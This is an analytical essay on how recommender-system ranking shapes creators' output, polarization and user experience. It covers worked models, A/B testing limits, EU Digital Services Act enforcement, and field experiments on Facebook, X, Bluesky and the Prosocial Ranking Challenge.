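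Creators make more of whatever the ranking rewards, and this can leave some viewers with nothing they want to watch. Suppose 70 viewers want comedy, 30 want science, and two creators each choose one subject. If both make comedy, they get 35 viewers each. Science would bring only 30, so neither switches. The demand for science doesn't appear in the data, because the science fans had nothing to click on.

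Rewarding creators by how much they benefit users could change this. If a science video is worth 3 points to each science fan and a comedy video 1 point to each comedy fan, the platform would offer 90 points for switching to science. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) cites a proof that rewarding creators by users' benefit gives a better guarantee of total welfare than rewarding them by traffic. The platform would still need a way to measure benefit, and creators would learn to exploit errors in that measure.

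Boutilier and colleagues compare finding the best mix of content to choosing sites for a fixed number of facilities so that they serve a whole population well. They say few large platforms, if any, plan the mix as a whole. A platform also cannot order creators to change what they make, for example from comedy to physics lessons, so it has to make the change worthwhile for them.

Rankings affect how much creators produce as well as what they make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who compete for the traffic a platform allocates. Its main finding is that more accurate recommendations please users immediately but weaken creators' motivation to produce. The paper also proves that the model always has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a set of production levels at which no creator can gain by changing only their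 own. The platform can therefore predict total output under any ranking rule.

A simplified case shows why. Two creators compete for T views a week from two equally large groups of viewers, each of which prefers a different creator. Making a video costs a creator as much as c views are worth. The ranker makes each video by a viewer's preferred creator a times as likely to appear as one by the other creator. If the creators post x₁ and x₂ videos, the first creator's profit, measured in views, is

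(T/2) × [ax₁ / (ax₁ + x₂) + x₁ / (x₁ + ax₂)] − cx₁

The first fraction is the creator's share of views among their own fans, and the second is their share among the rival's fans. Each creator adds videos until one more would bring in only c extra views. At the equilibrium, both post

x = (T/c) × m(1 − m)

where m = a/(a + 1) is the share of views that go to the viewer's preferred creator. The table uses T = 1,000 and c = 10.

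| Share of views going to the preferred creator | Videos per creator per week |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 9 |

When the ranker already sends most viewers to their favourite creator, an extra video draws few views away from a rival, so creators make fewer videos. A fan who wants twelve new videos a week from one creator gets them when the ranker is 80% accurate, but not when it is 90% accurate.

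The model assumes that creators work only for views, whereas a hobbyist might continue without them. But there is field evidence that ranking affects production. The paper cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues on a large video-sharing network, in which ranking by popularity increased viewing but could reduce the number of videos people made. A platform that measured only viewing would have counted this as a success, even if people were making fewer videos. In another experiment the paper cites, creators whose videos got extra exposure made significantly more of them, without a loss of quality.

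Creators' goals also matter. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that most earlier models assume creators want to reach as many people as possible, and instead studies creators who want engagement. These creators may prefer a small audience that comments often to a large one that rarely interacts with their work.

### Divided groups and rival recommenders

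A feed can also drive groups apart while satisfying everyone in them. Suppose each side of a political dispute enjoys posts that ridicule the other. Both sides rate their feeds highly, and their ratings don't reflect the growing hostility between them.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a society in which recommendations change how people treat each other. Its members play the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone they are linked to, each choosing to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, but a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 points while the cooperator loses 1. People tend to copy neighbours who score well. They can also try to replace a neighbour who defects, and a recommender suggests the replacement.

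Carvalho measures engagement by the number of contact replacements and social benefit by the final share of cooperators. The two conflict because people surrounded by cooperators have no reason to ask for new contacts. A recommender that introduced cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors also produced less cooperation than one that chose at random. Carvalho suspects this happened because the segregated defectors had few cooperators to copy, but did not test this.

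Carvalho then let people copy the recommenders of successful neighbours, so that recommenders competed for users in a network of 1,000 people. In the table, the "local rule" picks a contact of the neighbour being replaced. Random suggestions stand in for an engagement maximiser, because training a real one on a network this large took too much computing power.

| Recommenders in the network | Final share of cooperators |
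|---|---|
| Local rule alone | 0% |
| Random suggestions alone | 6% |
| Local rule (90% of users at the start) and random suggestions | 0% |
| Local rule (90%) and four others | 43% |
| Random suggestions (90%) and one that suggests cooperators | 47% |
| One that suggests cooperators, alone | 52% |

Competition between recommenders can spread a good one only after someone has built it. In Carvalho's results, competition made the society better off only when one of the competitors suggested cooperators, and no competitive mix did as well as that recommender alone. Carvalho nonetheless concludes that competition generally helps.

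The result also depends on how readily people switch. Carvalho made users ten times as sensitive to a neighbour's success when copying a recommender as when copying behaviour, because competition otherwise had almost no effect. If a neighbour scored 20 points more, a user had a 52% chance of copying their behaviour but a 73% chance of copying their recommender. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates some inertia by letting users reconsider their recommender only periodically. Real users who leave a social network also lose their contacts there, which makes switching harder still. Competition between feeds on the same network, as on Bluesky, avoids that loss. Carvalho also warns of a bait and switch, in which a recommender serves people well until it dominates and then exploits them.

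### Why an A/B test can miss the harm

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. Bart Goethals said in a talk that these tests often measure only short-term behaviour, such as the share of recommendations people click on (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, seminar report, *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*). Robin Burke told the same seminar that there is little agreement among researchers on how to measure the benefit to creators and others who do not receive the recommendations.

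A longer test solves only part of the problem. Suppose the platform with two creators tests a ranker that raises the share of views going to the preferred creator from 80% to 90%. If 1% of users get the new ranker, each creator cuts output from 16 videos a week to 15.93, and the test shows only that users are better matched to creators. After full release, each creator's output falls to 9. Testing the ranker on half of all users would lower output to 12.5, but treated and untreated users would choose from the same reduced supply, so comparing them would not reveal the loss.

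Users also affect one another. Suppose a new ranking makes each user write one more hostile comment a week, and a second if all their friends have it too. Releasing it to everyone would add two comments per user. If a random half of users get it, they write 1.5 more than before, while the other half write 0.5 more in response to their friends. The test measures a difference of one comment, half the true effect.

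### Tests that catch more

Cluster randomisation gives the new version to whole groups of connected people, such as cities, and withholds it from others. If 90% of each user's friends are in the same cluster, the measured effect in the last example rises to 1.9 comments. The cost is precision. With n people per cluster and a correlation of ρ between people in the same cluster, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

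1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 100 cities of 10,000 users each and a correlation of only 0.01 between users in the same city, assigning whole cities instead of individuals multiplies the variance by about 101. The million users then give as much information as about 9,900 people assigned individually. City clusters also capture little of the response of creators whose audiences span many cities. Dividing users by language would capture more of it, but there are few languages to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

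A long-running holdout keeps a small random group of users on the old version for months or years. Facebook's two-year test of removing quality terms showed why the duration matters. A holdout can also reveal harms that are too small to detect one at a time. If each of fifty releases reduces satisfaction by 0.1%, users who received none of them will be about 5% more satisfied than everyone else.

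People in a holdout group, who don't get the new ranking, still see posts by friends and creators who have adapted to it. This limits what Facebook's 2018 well-being survey could show about its "meaningful social interactions" changes. If publishers had responded to the changes by writing angrier posts, both groups could have seen them.

A guardrail metric is a number that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if the change improves the main objective. For example, a guardrail on late-night use could have stopped the short-video platform's celebrity bedtime campaign, which backfired and increased it. Guardrails catch only harms that someone anticipated, and having many of them produces false alarms. If a platform checks twenty independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. To protect creators, a platform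 would also have to track their total output over time, but a fall might be due to either the ranking or the summer holidays.

### Simulators and outside audits

Designers can simulate a full release before anyone experiences it. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulation as a way to approximate parts of the ecosystem that are expensive, unsafe or impossible to observe directly. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a Google tool for building such simulations. Its users write probabilistic rules for how viewers, creators and sellers behave, and the software can learn hidden quantities in those rules from data.

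A simulation's results depend on the rules it uses for creators' behaviour. A simulated creator who cares only about views will always cut production when an extra video brings fewer views, even if real creators would not. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) grants that accurate simulation is difficult but argues that platforms have very few other ways to optimise what they really want over time. A simulator is most useful for finding which assumptions would make a change dangerous, so that the platform can test them in a field experiment.

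Outside auditors can decide for themselves which harms to look for. They can run test accounts, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. Test accounts show how a feed responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour, but no real person behaves exactly like one. Volunteers' feeds are real, but volunteers may differ from other users. Neither method lets auditors control how the whole platform ranks content, so they cannot easily tell whether the algorithm caused creators to change. They need internal data or the company's cooperation to find out, which the law can sometimes compel.

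### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover the largest platforms, meaning services that reach 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them (Peers, 2026). In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (European Commission, list of designated services).

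Article 34 of the Act requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how recommender systems contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or users' well-being. Article 35 requires measures to reduce the risks, such as testing and changing the recommender. Under Article 38, each recommender must have at least one option that is not based on profiling. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Commission takes the lead*.

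The duty to assess risks works well for side effects because it applies even if no user complains. Its main weakness is that each company writes its own assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the online marketplace Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that Temu had not adequately assessed how its recommender could spread illegal products. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that these rules should also have helped prevent X's chatbot from producing sexualised images of children. The Commission has been investigating both the chatbot and X's recommender since January 2026.

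### What enforcement has changed

By 6 November 2026, the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the Act. None of its final decisions had yet required a social network to change what its feed optimises for.

Enforcement has done more to enable outside scrutiny. After its fine, X agreed to give eligible researchers free and timely access to public data and to lift its ban on their collecting it automatically, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*. X has six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor will then check it. Public data can show which posts spread, but not which users the ranker showed them to or why.

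The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* reports that Temu has to study its recommender more closely and will examine whether its recommendations increase the spread of illegal goods and how sellers manipulate those recommendations. The clearest change involving feeds without profiling came from the Dutch court case that made Meta alter Facebook and Instagram.

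The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta extend to the ranking itself. In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) listed TikTok's highly personalised recommender among the features that might harm users, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In July, the Commission told Meta to base its recommendations less on engagement, according to *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026). *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, so it is hard for a company to know when it has changed enough.

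The European Commission made the most specific demands on 6 November, more than two and a half years after it opened its first proceedings against TikTok. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to escape, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok can respond before the final decision and calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

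Removing viewing time from TikTok's ranking would help someone who can't stop watching weight-loss videos but never likes them. It would also remove most of what TikTok knows about people who watch without pressing anything. Likes and comments would probably count for more, so creators would have a stronger reason to beg for them or provoke them. A small A/B test would miss this change in creators' behavior. TikTok could learn more by removing the signal in a few countries first and tracking what creators there post, since many of them work mainly in their national language.

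## What happened when researchers changed real feeds

According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), platforms constantly run experiments on their own feeds but rarely disclose them. Outside researchers have changed real people's feeds in several ways. Some have worked with a platform, though few platforms allow this. Others have paid users to change a setting, or asked them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts after the platform has sent them. On an open network such as Bluesky, researchers can build their own feed.

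Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often ask people in surveys to rate each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 35 has a gap of 45 degrees.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram and agreed not to block any results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook ranked posts lower in a user's feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics, which cut these posts from about 54% to 36% of what people saw. People saw less uncivil language,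 and the posts that filled the gap came more from politically neutral sources than from the other side. Affective polarization and seven other political attitudes did not change measurably.

The chronological feeds that reduced time on both apps that year also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. Stray and colleagues note that chronological feeds did not affect polarization, and neither did limiting reshared posts or removing political advertisements.

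The like-minded experiment was large enough to rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations or more in any of the attitudes, but it could not rule out much smaller changes.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments switched off algorithms that people had already used for years, so the results could not show how an algorithm affects people who start using it. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed.

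People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved to the right on several issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching in the other direction had no measurable effect on political opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. If Facebook's algorithm had also influenced whom people followed, switching it off would not have undone that.

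This explanation fits opinions about issues better than it fits affective polarization, which did not change even when people switched X's algorithm on. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the surveys did not measure, and so respond differently to the same posts.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm but changed the position of certain posts. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. It lasted ten days, and participants saw their normal feeds for the first three.

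A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of the average feed.

In one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about eleven hostile posts a day on average, which raised exposure by 23% and left people 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of downranking hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

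People shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in surveys placed inside the feed, but surveys after the experiment found no difference in emotions. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly, though Piccardi and colleagues say a larger study might detect small effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

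### Quieter extremes on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues built complete feeds on Bluesky for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was chronological, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one reduced the influence of extreme users.

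After the election, the engagement feed contained about 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content than the chronological feed. People who used the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Of all participants, 13.6% ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% produced three-quarters of that engagement.

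The redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election. But the feed did not significantly change partisan animosity.

It is less clear which part of the redesign made the feed calmer. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The experiment therefore cannot show that giving heavy posters less influence would be enough on its own.

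### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared alternative rankers over a longer period. Researchers entered designs in a competition, and expert judges helped choose three. Stray and colleagues added two more, based on Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the tone of text. Jigsaw partly funded the tests of those two.

From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankers to Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 American participants each saw feeds ordered by one of the five rankers or in the platforms' normal order. The extension delayed every feed equally, including the control group's, so that slower loading could not explain any differences between groups.

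*Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that Perspective rated highly for six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved hostile ones down, using the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several ratings. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar tactics. Suppose a moving personal story that also attacks a group scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a dry explanation scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The simpler ranker puts the story first, but the ranker with penalties gives the story 0.2 and the explanation 0.45, so it puts the explanation first.

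*Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable. This design was the closest to Community Notes, but it relied on the model's predictions instead of real raters' approval, and the team did not systematically check those predictions. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with posts showing something surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. *Add News* inserted posts on topics the user had been seeing. These posts came from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics and made up at most 15% of the feed.

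### Effects on polarization, experience and time

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. That would move someone at the median to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5. The US gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so Stray and colleagues compare the change to reversing two and a half years of growth. The result is consistent with the 2020 Facebook experiment, which could rule out only effects more than four times as large.

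About half of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Neither half is statistically significant separately, and the total isn't significant at the usual 5% level either. Only the full index, which also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is significant at that level. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but the 2.1 measures only warmth towards the other party.

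Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. Stray and colleagues also asked participants about their feelings in short surveys inside the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues had, but found no significant effects, possibly because few people answered.

Reported experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This index is based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes, which makes a false alarm more likely, as it does with guardrail metrics. If the significance threshold were ten times as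 strict to allow for this, only the result for experience would still pass.

Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (roughly 11%), but 0.32 more on X (roughly 11%). Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X on their computers.

The paper presents these time figures as averages for all five rankers, but they nearly match its separate figures for the two Perspective rankers and may cover only those. A simple average of the five rankers' results gives 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.12 fewer on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. These changes go in the same directions, but the increase on X is less than half the paper's figure.

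### Comparing the rankers

An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level when compared with the control group.

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
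| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankers reduced polarization significantly on their own: Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. This does not prove they work better than the others. The plausible ranges for Add News (−0.08 to −0.01) and Diverse Approval (−0.05 to +0.02) overlap, so those two could be equally effective. Stray acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart. Stray and colleagues suggest that pushing hostile posts down may matter as well as promoting constructive ones, but the difference between the two Perspective rankers could be due to chance.

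Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the most attractive combination of results. It reduced polarization and raised trust without significantly worsening people's experience, and total time across the three sites hardly changed. Add News reduced polarization about as much but had the worst effect on experience. It also did not improve news knowledge, which was its main purpose.

Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that some rankers removed posts people valued. The second explanation does not fit Add News well, because that ranker removed no posts, although it pushed some further down. According to the blog post, the team had not tested the rankers on users first, so a better version might annoy people less.

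Diverse Approval cut time spent on X by about 17% without significantly reducing polarization. A ranker designed to help society can therefore reduce the time people spend on a platform and achieve little social benefit. The more encouraging results on X support the narrower conclusion that companies have not always found the best available compromise between profit and social benefit. Some changes might improve social outcomes without reducing engagement.

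Time on a platform is a poor measure of how people feel about it. Challenging Stereotypes kept people on X longer, but they reported worse experiences. People on Bluesky enjoyed the platform more with the calmer feed.

### How far the results carry

The participants were an unusual group. Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people, and fewer than 4% ended up in the study. Participants had to use Chrome and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates under every ranker, so dropout probably did not cause the effects. But people who stay in a study for months may respond differently from those who leave.

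About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032), which makes the imbalance less of a concern. However, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats, a drop that isn't visible in the overall average. That may be a chance result, since the team compared many subgroups.

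The effect may also depend on X. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015, and the true effect could easily be zero. When Stray and colleagues excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate was again 0.027. Changing Facebook and Reddit alone might achieve less, but the smaller sample makes it hard to tell.

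Although the experiment lasted six months, the polarization results cover a shorter period. Three of the rankers did not start until October, and not until 21 October on Facebook, a week or two before participants answered the pre-election survey. By the final survey, people had used their new feeds for about three to four months. The experiment also took place around a tense American election. There may be less hostility to reduce in a quieter year, and a measure of the gap between two parties is hard to apply to countries with many parties.

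### Whether the effect would grow at full scale

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopts one of these rankers for everyone, partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Suppose the effect grows in proportion to exposure. If participants saw the new ranking for only 30% of their time on social media, the lowest share the recruiters allowed, covering phones as well would raise the effect from 0.027 to 0.09 standard deviations. If they saw it for half that time, the effect would rise only to 0.054. Both effects would still be too small for the 2020 Facebook experiment to rule out.

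Another reason is that people influence one another. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized people liked and shared less polarizing content, so changing everyone's feed could also improve what people see from their friends. The experiment, like an ordinary A/B test, could not measure this effect.

Creators' responses could make the largest difference if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, but they are also the best reason to doubt that it would help. If constructive posts reached more people, politicians and journalists might write more of them, but they might also learn to disguise attacks with the personal stories and polite language that Perspective rates highly. Stray and colleagues had to drop Perspective's "nuance" rating because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used it for everyone, writers could have gained an audience just by writing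 longer posts. The experiment included too few readers to give creators a reason to respond, so its results cannot show which response would be more common.

The starting figure is uncertain, as the data are compatible with a fall in polarization of about 0.003 to 0.05 standard deviations. A figure near the bottom of that range would still be very small after multiplication.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. One-off methods, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off. A ranker has an advantage over these methods because a platform can keep it running indefinitely. But the experiment lasted months, so it cannot show whether the effect would grow, level off or fade over several years.

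Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. It will let people use such feeds on their phones. People who choose a prosocial feed may already be less hostile than others, so the project will need random assignment to measure the feed's effect. Most custom feeds on Bluesky have very few subscribers, so creators have little reason to adapt to those feeds.

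### Lower polarization as a contested aim

Some people would object to these rankers even if they worked perfectly. Hostility towards a party can be a reasonable response to what it does, and a group whose rights are under threat may need anger to win support. A company that ranks posts to make people feel warmer towards their opponents takes a position on how people should conduct politics. The results strengthen the objection, since people also felt less warmly towards their own party, which many of them would not consider an improvement.

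Stray and colleagues reply that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not eliminate conflict or enforce agreement. They draw on conflict resolution and agonistic theories of democracy, which treat lasting disagreement as a normal and healthy part of politics. In their view, disagreement becomes harmful when it hardens into loyalty to one side and hostility to the other, which can weaken support for democratic rules and lead to violence.

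This answers the charge that Stray and colleagues want everyone to agree, but it assumes that hostility leads to harm, which is disputed. They acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence that affective polarization leads to undemocratic attitudes or violence. Their own experiment reduced polarization slightly but did not change support for violence or empathy for the other party.

The reply also doesn't resolve how a ranker should distinguish destructive anger from justified anger. Perspective's definition of moral outrage covers anger at anyone who seems to violate the writer's ethical values, which would include a victim's anger about a racist attack. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic lowers the score of such a post. Stray and colleagues measured how participants felt about the two parties, but not whether people with legitimate grievances lost part of their audience.
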